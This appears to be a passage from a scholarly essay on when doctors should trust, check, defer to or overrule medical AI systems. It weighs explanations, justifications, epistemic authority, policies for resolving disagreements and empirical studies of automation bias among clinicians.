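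*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) discusses a related objection from Cynthia Rudin. She argues that an explanation faithful to everything a model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must then be wrong about something.

The regress is a good reason not to trust a heatmap without checking it, but Durán and Jongsma's own theory offers a way to stop it. An explaining program is also an opaque process, so good evidence that it is reliable could justify believing it. Researchers could test it by covering the cells it marks as important, then those it marks as unimportant, and seeing whether the system's result changes in each case. If it passed many such tests, the oncologist would have reason to believe its heatmaps without a third program. But the explaining program would need its own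 validation study, and in variant B the oncologist doesn't have one even for the system.

An incomplete explanation can also expose an error. Suppose the heatmap shows that a pen mark in the corner of the slide had the most influence on the "high risk" result. The oncologist would still know very little about how the system works, but she would know enough to distrust this result. A heatmap that highlighted the snow would have been just as useful to the family with the dog classifier in Babushkina's example.

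A heatmap that highlights the tumour is much less informative, because the system could be relying on the right cells and still misclassifying them. Explanations are therefore better at supplying defeaters than justification, but they aren't dependable even for supplying defeaters. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues which found that explanations may fail to reveal a model's reliance on a spurious pattern.

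### Reasons a doctor can assess

Even a perfect explanation of how a system works might leave a doctor wondering whether its output was right. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, illustrate the difference between explanation and justification with someone who dislikes a colleague and therefore reports him for stealing office supplies. His dislike explains the report, but the report is justified because stealing is wrong.

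Muralidharan and colleagues propose a "justifying AI" that would give doctors justifications of this sort. One algorithm makes a recommendation and another produces a medical argument for it. Similar programs already exist for identifying birds. When one algorithm labels a photograph as a western grebe, the other cites the bird's long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eyes, a description specific enough to rule out a Laysan albatross. Doctors are trained to assess medical arguments, so if the argument for a treatment sounded like nonsense, the doctor would have a sign that the recommendation was wrong.

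Muralidharan and colleagues recognise that medical knowledge is incomplete, so some of the best recommendations will have no plausible justification yet. A doctor who rejects all of these will sometimes reject the right treatment.

The opposite danger is that the justifications will be too convincing. Lim and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the justifying-AI proposal, imagine a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions. He can make a good case for anything, so his case for chemotherapy is no evidence that it is the right treatment.

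Persuasiveness can destroy the value of a justification. Suppose a system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor finds fault with the justification for 60 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. If a justification looks faulty to her, the output has a 40% chance of being wrong (60 of 150). If it looks sound, the chance is about 5% (40 of 850). But suppose the system becomes so persuasive that she finds fault with only 5% of the justifications for wrong outputs and 5% of those for right ones. The chance of a wrong output is then 10% whether the justification looks faulty or sound, so her assessment doesn't help her identify errors.

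Lim and colleagues would usually prefer doctors to have an accurate explanation of how the system reached its recommendation, and to engage with it as critically as they would with a colleague's reasons. In one of their cases, a doctor plans one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If the doctor had deferred to the system, this patient would have had the same treatment, but the doctor would have learned nothing that could help future patients. Lim and colleagues treat such explanations as a benefit to weigh against any loss of accuracy, not a requirement, and accept that in an emergency there may be no time to study them.

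The genetic association, which the doctor confirmed for herself, justifies her change of mind in this case. The explanation only showed her where to look. It would be less helpful if the influential factor made no medical sense. Lim and colleagues discuss a patient called Hal, for whom a system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, largely because he likes playing badminton. They suggest that his doctor could take badminton as a sign of an active lifestyle and ask him about his values. That conversation might well be worth having, but the doctor would be guessing at the connection between badminton and palliative care, and so supplying a justification that the system had not given.

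### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation might make a doctor better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or it might just make her more willing to follow all of them. The table gives invented figures for yes-or-no questions on which a doctor who rejects the system's answer gives the opposite one.

| | Right answers she follows | Wrong answers she follows | Correct decisions per 100 if the system is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions per 100 if it is right 40% of the time |
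|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 62 | 46 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 90% | 74 | 42 |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 40% | 84 | 72 |

The persuasive explanation improves her decisions if the system is good and worsens them if the system is bad, so it is a poor substitute for knowing whether the system is good. The informative explanation helps her do better than always following the system, even when the system is good.

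Some real explanations are informative. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the areas that had influenced its output than when they saw the output alone. With the highlighting, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

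Other results are less encouraging. Hatherley and colleagues mention one experiment in which uninformative explanations produced about as much trust as genuine ones, and another in which explanations of untrained models looked reassuring. Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues as evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance, though they note that the effect depends on the type of explanation and the task. Hatherley and colleagues cite the same study as finding that explanations failed to reduce automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice against other available evidence) and sometimes increased it.

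More recent studies also give mixed results. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of glaucoma referrals by Gomez and colleagues as part of the evidence that explanations change how much weight clinicians give AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin conditions, lay participants who saw explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Cheatle and Banks (2026) found that people who hand diagnostic tasks to AI can misjudge how accurate their decisions are.

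Lack and colleagues focus mainly on *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that many language models generate before their final answer. Generating it tends to make the answer more accurate. Many products display this text, or a summary of it, as the model's "reasoning", although it does not always reflect the process that produced the answer. Lack and colleagues argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a thinker to whom people could hand over a judgement. People are likely to do so if they also believe that the system is more objective or more expert than they are. In an earlier study, some clinicians who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

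Lack and colleagues describe how displayed reasoning could foster deference, but they did not run an experiment to test this argument. They accept that displayed reasoning doesn't always increase deference, and much of their clinical evidence concerns other kinds of explanation. Still, they recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs.

That recommendation goes too far, because displayed reasoning can contain claims the reader can check. If a model advises stopping a drug because the patient's potassium was dangerously high yesterday, the doctor can open the laboratory results. This check is useful whether or not the potassium level influenced the model. She should treat the text as a list of things to look up, and not trust it more because it sounds thoughtful.

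### Lithium and the reasons doctors owe their patients

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors often manage without explanations. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) recounts his examples, which include aspirin as well as lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. London thinks that careful tests of a treatment are often more reliable than the theories behind it. If so, doctors should judge an opaque algorithm by its test results too.

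Chan replies that the comparison with lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows that her patient has unstable moods, and she can look up how often the drug worked in trials and whether her patient resembles the people in them. She therefore understands the main factors in her decision. If an opaque system recommends a treatment, she doesn't know which facts about her patient affected the recommendation.

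In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on this debate and found no consensus. They reply to Chan that a doctor can also compare her patient with the people whose data the developers used to train the system. Chan anticipates this reply and objects that the doctor still wouldn't know how much weight the system gave to age or ethnicity. But the parallel with lithium is closer than Chan allows, because a lithium trial also doesn't show which features made the drug work for some patients and not for others.

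A better reason to treat algorithms differently from drugs is that their performance is more fragile. Blackman and Veerapen quote the case of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Poor lighting in a hospital is unlikely to stop a drug from working. However, Blackman and Veerapen point out that the remedy for such failures is better development and testing, not an explanation of each output.

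Chan also argues that doctors owe their patients reasons. Respecting patients' dignity and autonomy includes letting them ask questions and giving them informative answers. This also has practical benefits, since a patient who understands an upsetting diagnosis may be less inclined to deny it, and one who knows why she needs chemotherapy may be more willing to endure the side effects.

How much of a reason the doctor must give depends on what she is telling the patient. In variant A, the oncologist can say that women in the high-risk group relapsed much more often than women in the low-risk group, which is the same kind of reason she could give for prescribing lithium. Blackman and Veerapen draw a comparison with doctors telling patients that a condition is idiopathic, meaning that its cause is unknown. Patients can make informed choices despite such gaps in explanation.

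A validation study can support a prediction about relapse, but it can't show that a decision to refuse treatment takes proper account of what the patient values. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine telling a patient that an algorithm has classified him as ineligible for chemotherapy, that nobody can say exactly why, and that the algorithm is rarely wrong. They think this is unsatisfactory because the lack of a justification suggests that the decision may not be justifiable. The decision might be based only on whether chemotherapy would prolong his life, and not on whether it would improve it, so he needs reasons he can dispute.

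### When checking is easier than producing

Chan allows doctors to use an opaque system as a "co-pilot" if they can independently confirm that its output is accurate. He compares this to using a spellchecker. A writer who has overlooked a mistake can usually recognize it when the program points it out.

Recognising a right answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to reach 83. If she is given the answer, 83 × 97, she can check it with one multiplication, without knowing who or what produced it or how reliable that source usually is.

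A lawyer is in a similar position when an AI system suggests a precedent. Finding the case might have taken her all afternoon, but she can look up the citation in a minute and read the decision to see whether it supports her argument. Courts have punished lawyers who cited invented cases without checking them.

Even an easy check helps only if people do it. Lack and colleagues, citing 2026 research by Chapekis and colleagues, report that fewer than 1% of searchers clicked a link to verify Google's AI summaries. They also cite 2025 work by Ding and colleagues on citations in chatbots' answers as evidence that even random content can increase trust if it looks like support. A lawyer can therefore become more confident in an answer because it has citations, even if she never opens them and is no better informed.

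How much work it takes to check an answer also depends on the answer. If a system marks a spot on a lung scan, a radiologist can look at the spot. If it reports that the scan is clear, she has to read the whole scan to confirm it, which is the work she hoped to avoid. Likewise, the lawyer can quickly confirm that a decision supports her client, but she can't as quickly rule out that another decision goes against him.

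In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. Suppose an AI system writes a long proof, in a language called Lean, that no method can solve a certain problem in fewer than a given number of operations. Proofs in Lean are precise enough for a program to verify that every step follows from the rules of logic.

A mathematician can rely on this proof without trusting its author, human or artificial, or following every step herself. She does need to trust the checking program, Lean, which many other people use and can test, and to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on. If the definition of an "operation" left out some of the work, Lean could accept a proof of a different theorem from the one mathematicians cared about. Reading the statement takes expertise, but usually far less effort than checking the whole proof.

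The oncologist can't check "high risk" in this way, because she must decide about chemotherapy before anyone can know whether the patient will relapse. She can confirm that the slide belongs to her patient and that the system received the right clinical facts, but these checks only rule out some sources of error. The outcomes of many patients may eventually show whether the system is reliable, but too late to help this patient.

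Chan would allow the oncologist to rely on an output she can't confirm only if her patient's situation were so dire that there was little to lose. This condition is too strict, because it would forbid her to use even the well-tested system in variant A. It would also rule out many of the outputs that make AI attractive. Chan acknowledges that these systems appeal partly because they can find solutions beyond what a physician could know or look up.

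### Matching the remedy to the advice

| Advice | What helps most | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A precedent for a legal argument | Reading the decision | Whether other decisions go against it |
| A mathematical proof in Lean | Running the checking program | Whether the formal statement captures the intended claim |
| A suspicious spot on a scan | A highlighted image, which the radiologist then examines | Whether the system missed something elsewhere |
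| A recommendation to give or refuse treatment | Medical reasons that doctor and patient can dispute | Whether persuasive reasons are also good ones |
| A prognosis | Evidence that the system is reliable for similar patients | Whether the prediction is true of this patient |

In variant B, the oncologist has the system's prognosis but no evidence that the system is reliable. A heatmap might give her grounds to reject the prognosis, but it can't give her adequate grounds to accept it. A medical justification might cite the tumour's size and the lymph nodes. If these are enough to show that her patient is at high risk, she could have reached that conclusion without the system. If they aren't, the system may have detected something that doctors can't see, but then she can't confirm it on medical grounds and still needs the validation study.

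## Who should give way when expert and algorithm disagree?

An expert needs grounds for relying on her own judgement, just as she does for relying on a tool. Suppose the oncologist in variant A has good evidence that her system predicts relapse better than she does. The system returns "high risk", but she thinks the risk is low and follows her own judgement. If the cancer comes back, her patient could fairly ask why she preferred the judgement she had reason to think was worse.

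Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that if diagnostic systems are more accurate than doctors, refusing to use them means preferring worse diagnoses. But a doctor who uses such a system still has to decide what to do when its output conflicts with her own opinion. Philosophers call this conflict a disagreement, usually without implying that the software has opinions.

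### When is a system an authority?

An artificial epistemic authority is a system that is much better placed than its user to get answers right in some domain. The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 for revising the usual concept of epistemic authority, which was designed for people, to cover AI. According to Bell, Hauswald defines an authority as anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should adopt the belief it suggests. Bell objects that this definition would make tree rings an authority on the age of trees.

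A definition of authority that compares the system with its user is more helpful here, because a very reliable system need not be an authority for someone equally reliable. The gap in reliability also has to be large enough to matter. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) says that we would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

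Jäger also distinguishes authorities in fact from *recognised* authorities, whom the other person correctly believes to be superior. The oncologist's system could be a recognised authority for her in variant A. In variant B it may be an authority in fact, but she has no reason to think so, and in variant C she mistakenly thinks it is one. The worry about ignoring a better judge therefore applies most clearly to variant A.

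### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons on the question, a view called preemptionism. Her main argument, known as the track-record argument, adapts one that Joseph Raz made about authority in general. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and a tool 90%. If the expert always adopts the tool's answer, she will also be right 90% of the time. If she sometimes lets her own reasons outweigh it, she will probably be right between 80% and 90% of the time.

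On the rival total-evidence view, a person should give the authority's verdict a lot of weight, but add it to her own reasons rather than discard them. One motive for this view is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without explaining. The instructor knew the journey by heart, but may never have considered the trainee's reasons, which could have been good.

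Preemptionists reply that an authority has often considered those reasons already, so counting them again would be a mistake. Double counting is a real danger with algorithms. If the oncologist's system has already factored in the patient's lymph nodes, she shouldn't raise its estimate because the lymph nodes look bad. But that is a reason for her to find out what information the system used, not to disregard everything she knows.

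### What agreement and disagreement tell an expert

The same two figures show what the expert can learn by comparing her answer with the tool's. Suppose they each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and that each is as accurate when the correct answer is "yes" as when it is "no". The table compares the results when their mistakes are independent with the results when they tend to make the same mistakes.

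| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the tool right | 180 | 120 |
| Only the expert right | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Chance they are right when they agree | 97% | 91% |
| Chance the tool is right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |

If their mistakes are independent, the expert and the tool agree on 740 questions and are right about 720 of them, or 97%. They disagree on 260, and the tool is right about 180 of those, or 69%. So in an ordinary disagreement the tool is more likely to be right than the expert, but much less likely than its 90% record suggests.

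This supports the total-evidence view. An expert who replaced her own reasons with the tool's answer would be 90% confident in it whether or not she had independently reached the same answer. If a treatment is worth its side effects only when the diagnosis is at least 80% likely, she would give it in both cases. An expert who also took account of her own answer would be 97% confident and treat if the two answers agreed, but 69% confident and look for more evidence if they differed. Jäger reports that, more generally, adopting an authority's degree of confidence usually conflicts with Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

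The track-record argument still shows that the expert shouldn't overrule the tool merely because she disagrees. If their mistakes are independent, overruling helps only where she can pick out cases in which she is more likely to be right than the tool. Suppose she overrules it in 60 of the 260 disagreements and is right in 45 of them. She corrects 45 wrong answers and replaces 15 right ones with wrong ones, which raises the number of correct answers from 900 to 930. But if she picks the 60 at random, she will be right in only about 18 of them, and the total will fall to about 877. Feeling strongly that the tool is wrong helps only if she is right more often in those disagreements than in the others.

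When an expert and a tool tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is less reassuring and the expert has less to gain by overruling the tool. In the second column, the tool is right 90% of the time overall and barely more often when the expert agrees with it, and she could correct it in only 20 cases. They might share mistakes because both learned from the same textbook cases, or because the developers trained the tool on diagnoses by doctors like her.

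### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that three familiar objections to preemptionism become stronger when the authority is an AI system.

The first is that authorities can overlook something the user knows. Lange thinks users are especially likely to assume that an opaque system with an impressive record already takes their reasons into account. A nurse might assume this of the sepsis monitor described earlier, even though it didn't account for the patient's beta-blockers.

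The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also objects that people who grow up among extremists will choose extremists as their authorities, and preemptionism then gives them no way to correct what they have learned. Lange adds that AI systems can shape which information their users see, and that they don't show the hesitation or confused reasoning that might make someone doubt a human authority. Jäger points out that Lackey's objection has less force if an authority must actually be better placed than the person deferring, since extremists aren't. But this does little to help the oncologist in variant C, who can't tell that her system is not an authority. A hospital could also entrench an error by training a new version of a tool on diagnoses that doctors made by following the old one.

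Lange's remaining objection is that preemption requires people to stop basing their beliefs on good reasons. People can usually reconstruct at least part of a human authority's reasoning, but an opaque system may give the doctor no reasons to replace her own. A patient who only wants the right treatment might not mind, but a doctor who no longer weighs her own reasons is unlikely to notice when an important one was missing from the tool's data.

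Lange therefore recommends that people defer to a recognised artificial authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions.

| Condition | How it might arise for the oncologist |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | Researchers tested the system only on women, and the patient is a man |
| There are signs of bias or recurring errors | The hospital finds that slides from one scanner receive high scores too often |
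| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | A well-tested genetic test indicates a low risk |
| The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider | A new scan shows that the cancer has already spread |

These conditions are more practical than a general instruction to think critically. The oncologist can apply most of them without an explanation of how the system works if she knows how researchers tested it and what information it received.

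The third condition is harder to apply when the expert herself disagrees with the tool. If being right 80% of the time makes her "comparably reliable" to a tool that is right 90% of the time, every disagreement gives her a reason to withhold deference; if it doesn't, her dissent alone is never a reason to do so. The calculation suggests that she should usually accept the tool's verdict but with less confidence, an option that Lange's rule leaves out.

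The fourth condition also needs a limit, because an expert almost always has some information the system lacks. The oncologist may know that her patient recently changed jobs, but this is no reason to doubt a prediction about relapse. She needs evidence that would shift the probability enough to change the verdict.

### Can authority belong to the human and the machine together?

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They reject the view that people are obliged to rely on a highly accurate system because of its superior expertise. But they argue that when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. *New Publication*, a summary from the University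 of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, adds that AI on its own can have only "weak" authority, in certain contexts.

They may be right about expertise, since a system could predict relapse from slides without understanding cancer. But a patient has reason to want the more accurate prediction whether or not its source understands anything. Treating the expert and the tool as a hybrid authority also doesn't resolve their disagreements, because the pair must still choose between two answers. In the example with independent mistakes, the pair gets 800 answers right if the expert always prevails, 900 if the tool does, and 930 if she overrules it only in the 60 well-chosen cases. So whether the pair deserves to be an authority depends on how it settles disagreements.

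Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, give a different reason for keeping authority with doctors. They argue that medicine looks for causes as well as accurate correlations, while medical AI offers only correlations. Until medicine can accommodate this difference, they think doctors should use AI as one of many tools under the authority of medical practice. This is a good argument about treatment, as the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma shows. It is weaker when the question is only whether a cancer will return, because a correlation that holds up in new patients can answer that.

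Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues against granting authority to large language models, partly because they can't take responsibility for their outputs. Koskinen makes a similar point about science. Both points are reasons to make a person responsible for the decision, but they don't show that the person's judgment is more likely to be right than the algorithm's.

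### How often is the tool the better judge?

Researchers disagree about how many systems are better than the experts who use them. Lange cites the 2024 AI Index, an annual report on the field, which lists medical diagnosis among the tasks at which AI has surpassed human experts. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, reply that such claims are often inflated. The source they cite is also from 2024, and neither source is a good guide to the systems hospitals are installing now.

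Lange thinks few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. He requires sustained accuracy, regular checks on reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of his conditions for withholding deference applies. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest, if they have passed rigorous clinical tests and doctors can question unusual results. But regular checks affect whether a doctor has grounds for relying on a system, not whether it is more accurate than she is.

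Clinicians disagree about whether AI is more expert than they are. In interviews about melanoma detection for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some compared AI to a more expert colleague, and others to a peer or a less expert one. They could all be right, since clinicians differ in skill.

When a doctor and a system disagree, she needs to know how often each is right in such disagreements, which depends on how far their mistakes overlap as well as on their overall accuracy. An average comparison between the system and a group of specialists doesn't provide this. A hospital could find out by recording the doctor's answer before she sees the system's, and comparing both with biopsies or later outcomes. If the system was right in 86 of 100 disagreements, the doctor would need an unusually good reason to overrule it, but if it was right in 52,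 a disagreement would mainly be a reason to look again. Checking answers this way would be much harder for predictions about relapse.

### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague?

Pozzi and colleagues examine three general policies for doctors who disagree with an AI system and find fault with all of them.

One policy is for the expert to defer to the algorithm. Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with a superior system's, although they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. They allow that her practical know-how might sometimes excuse her for not following the system. In 2020, Grote and Berens discussed a dermatologist and an algorithm that give different diagnoses with similar confidence. They thought deferring would seem reasonable because developers had probably trained and validated the algorithm on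 the opinions of several expert clinicians. But this is also a reason to expect the algorithm to share those clinicians' mistakes. If dermatologists tend to miss the same melanomas, an algorithm trained on their opinions may miss them too, and testing it against those opinions wouldn't reveal the problem.

The opposite policy is for the doctor to overrule the system whenever they disagree, but then she makes the same decisions she would have made without it. Pozzi and colleagues recognise that the guidelines they discuss, including those of the World Health Organization, don't require this. The guidelines require people to be *able* to overrule a system but don't specify when they should. To show that overruling can be dangerous, Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 accident on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the English theme park Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after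 a human overruled a computerised safety system. They found little documentation of similar incidents in medicine, which may mean only that few people have looked for them.

Kempt and Nagel propose a third policy, the "rule of disagreement". A doctor may proceed if the system confirms her diagnosis, but must ask another doctor if it contradicts her. They argue that two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the result, but that a doctor can't do either with an opaque system. Without the rule, she must either follow an output she can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain what is wrong with it.

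The table shows the results of applying these policies to the 1,000 earlier cases, assuming that the second doctor is also right 80% of the time and that her mistakes are independent of the first doctor's and the tool's.

| Policy when they disagree | Correct answers if the first doctor's and tool's mistakes are independent | Correct answers if they share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always overrule the tool | 800 | 800 |
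| Always defer to the tool | 900 | 900 |
| Let a second doctor decide | 928 | 892 |
| Settle every disagreement correctly | 980 | 920 |

If the mistakes are independent, Kempt and Nagel's rule does better than deferring, though a second doctor has to examine 260 of the patients. If the first doctor and the tool share many mistakes, the rule does slightly worse, because the tool is right in 86% of the disagreements and the second doctor in only 80%. Two doctors with similar training probably also share mistakes with each other, which would make the rule less accurate in both columns.

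The rule also leaves every agreement unchecked. In a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand objected that a doctor and a system can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues, citing work by Rosenbacke and others, call this "false confirmation" and warn that it can strengthen a doctor's confidence in a mistake. In the example with shared mistakes, 80 wrong diagnoses would go unreviewed. A hospital could reduce the danger by sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second doctor.

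Agreement is worth even less if the doctor sees the system's answer before forming her own. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a shorter account of their proposal, Kempt and Nagel (2021) recognise that she might reason backwards from the machine's diagnosis to reach the same one. They suggest that the system could respond only after she has entered her own diagnosis, and otherwise appeal to doctors' ethical behaviour. Delaying the system's response is much better, because a doctor can be influenced by an answer without meaning to be.

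### Disagreements that accuracy can't settle

Pozzi and colleagues test the policies on an imaginary system called PE-TER, which recommends treatments for blood clots in the lungs. Their example patient is 75, with a small clot and a history of kidney disease and gut bleeding. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The system performs about as well as human clinicians, so it isn't an authority for her in the comparative sense.

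Such clots need prompt treatment, and a second opinion could delay it. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment. The larger problem is that Dr Parker and the system, like the physicians who disagreed about antibiotics for the preterm baby, may agree on the medical facts but weigh the risks differently. In that case, knowing that one of them is right about diagnoses 90% of the time doesn't help.

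The patient has told Dr Parker about bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about bleeding. If the system had no record of an earlier bleed, it lacked evidence about the risk, and she should ask for a new recommendation that takes the bleed into account. If it already had the full medical history, the patient's worry may not change the risk, but it does affect which risk the patient would rather take. Dr Parker should then explain both options and let the patient choose, whichever one the system recommended.

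Pozzi and colleagues conclude that doctors should find out why a disagreement has arisen before deciding how to respond, and that no standard protocol will suit every case. They suggest repeating a test, gathering more evidence or changing the treatment plan. Dr Parker, for example, might choose a short course of blood thinners. This could be sensible if there is evidence that a short course suits patients like hers, but being halfway between two recommendations is not a good enough reason to choose it. A compromise can expose a patient to the risk of bleeding without doing enough to treat the clot.

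Their advice also doesn't cover cases where a doctor has investigated and found nothing to explain the disagreement. If the question is factual and the hospital has good evidence that the system is usually right when it disagrees with doctors like her, she should follow it, unless a second opinion is likely to do better and there is time to get one. Without a standard protocol, she could too easily treat her own confidence as the missing explanation.

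## Does having a human make the final decision settle the moral question?

Hospitals usually leave the final decision to a doctor, whatever rule they adopt for disagreements between doctors and software. Many people think this is enough to make AI advice acceptable. They reason that as long as the oncologist is free to reject a "high risk" rating, she is the one treating the patient and the system is only advising her.

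A system has a human in the loop when a person must review or approve its output before it takes effect. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* calls the demand for such a person a "legal slogan" and says nobody has made clear what that person is supposed to do. Regulators often seem to assume that pairing a person with a machine will combine the strengths of both.

The demand that a human make the final decision has a serious moral basis. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that only people can be morally responsible for what happens to a patient, because a responsible agent must be able to regard a decision as her own, and AI systems lack the self-awareness to do so. They therefore oppose fully automated systems in medicine. If they are right, some person must be responsible when a patient has needless chemotherapy, but it doesn't follow that whoever approved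 the treatment had good grounds for doing so.

### A signature without grounds

Suppose the oncologist in variant B, who has no evidence about her system, reads "high risk", clicks "approve" and orders chemotherapy. If she can assess whether the prediction is right, her own assessment justifies the treatment and would have justified it without the system. If she can't, her approval adds no reason to believe the prediction, and her patient is no safer than if the software had ordered the drugs itself.

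This dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because experts can often assess part of an output. The oncologist can notice that a slide belongs to someone else, even if she can't see from it whether the cancer will return. An emergency doctor may know that beta-blockers would distort a sepsis monitor's output. An expert who forms her own opinion first can also learn something from whether the system's output matches it. In variant A, the oncologist also has the validation study.

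In all these cases, however, the expert's final say adds nothing to the grounds. They come from something she knows or has done, which a hospital could ask about directly.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. If so, experts who can't assess an output are also more likely to approve it, which makes their approval a weaker safeguard in practice.

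### What a reviewer is for

People may want a human reviewer to catch the system's errors. They may also want her to answer for the decision, by giving reasons for it and accepting blame if it was careless. The person the decision affects may want it to come from someone who understands what is at stake. Hospitals tend to assign all these jobs to one doctor, although the jobs require different abilities.

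| Job | What the reviewer needs | What she can do if she can't assess the output |
|---|---|---|
| Catch errors | A way of telling some wrong outputs from right ones | Notice only errors that show up in other ways, such as a mislabelled slide |
| Answer for the decision | Reasons she can give, and the power to decide otherwise | Answer for choosing to rely on the system, but not for the output |
| Grasp what is at stake | Knowledge of the person affected, and freedom to act on it | Do the job in full |

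The dilemma most seriously undermines the hope that a reviewer will catch errors. An oncologist who can't judge a prediction about relapse can still understand what chemotherapy would mean for a patient who plays the violin and dreads losing the feeling in her fingers. She can also explain why she consulted the system. But she can't tell the patient whether this particular prediction is wrong.

### Do experts catch the errors?

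In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured how often experts notice bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After answering a question, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites them. They judged whether the cited passages supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

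The physicians were much less likely to resist wrong advice when a citation seemed to support it. In 48 decisions, a physician had started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally, so something else about those questions may have misled the physicians. But they may also have relied on the citations instead of using them to check the answer, as citations are meant to be used.

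The study's counts also imply that CORA alone, with no physician review, was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians answered correctly in 31 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong, but incorrectly in 67 of those it got right, for a total of 608 correct answers. So they did better with CORA than without it, but would have done better still by copying its answer every time. These were exam-style questions, though, and a doctor with a real patient often knows things that no exam question includes.

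Warnings can help doctors notice errors. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, which the researchers derived from three different language models. The group shown the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, although the ratings themselves would need validation.

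*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether the form of AI advice affects radiologists' accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. They did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis alone or a list of five possible diagnoses produced no clear improvement.

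Radiologists followed a model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and about as often when it came with no real explanation. They followed it between 63% and 80% of the time when it came first in a list of five. This is surprising, because seeing alternatives might be expected to make people reconsider. The comparison is rough, because the model didn't make the same mistakes in every format. The model was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80%) than with a bare diagnosis (75%), which may account for some of the benefit. Still, the result is evidence against Lack and colleagues' advice to discourage people from asking models for their reasons.

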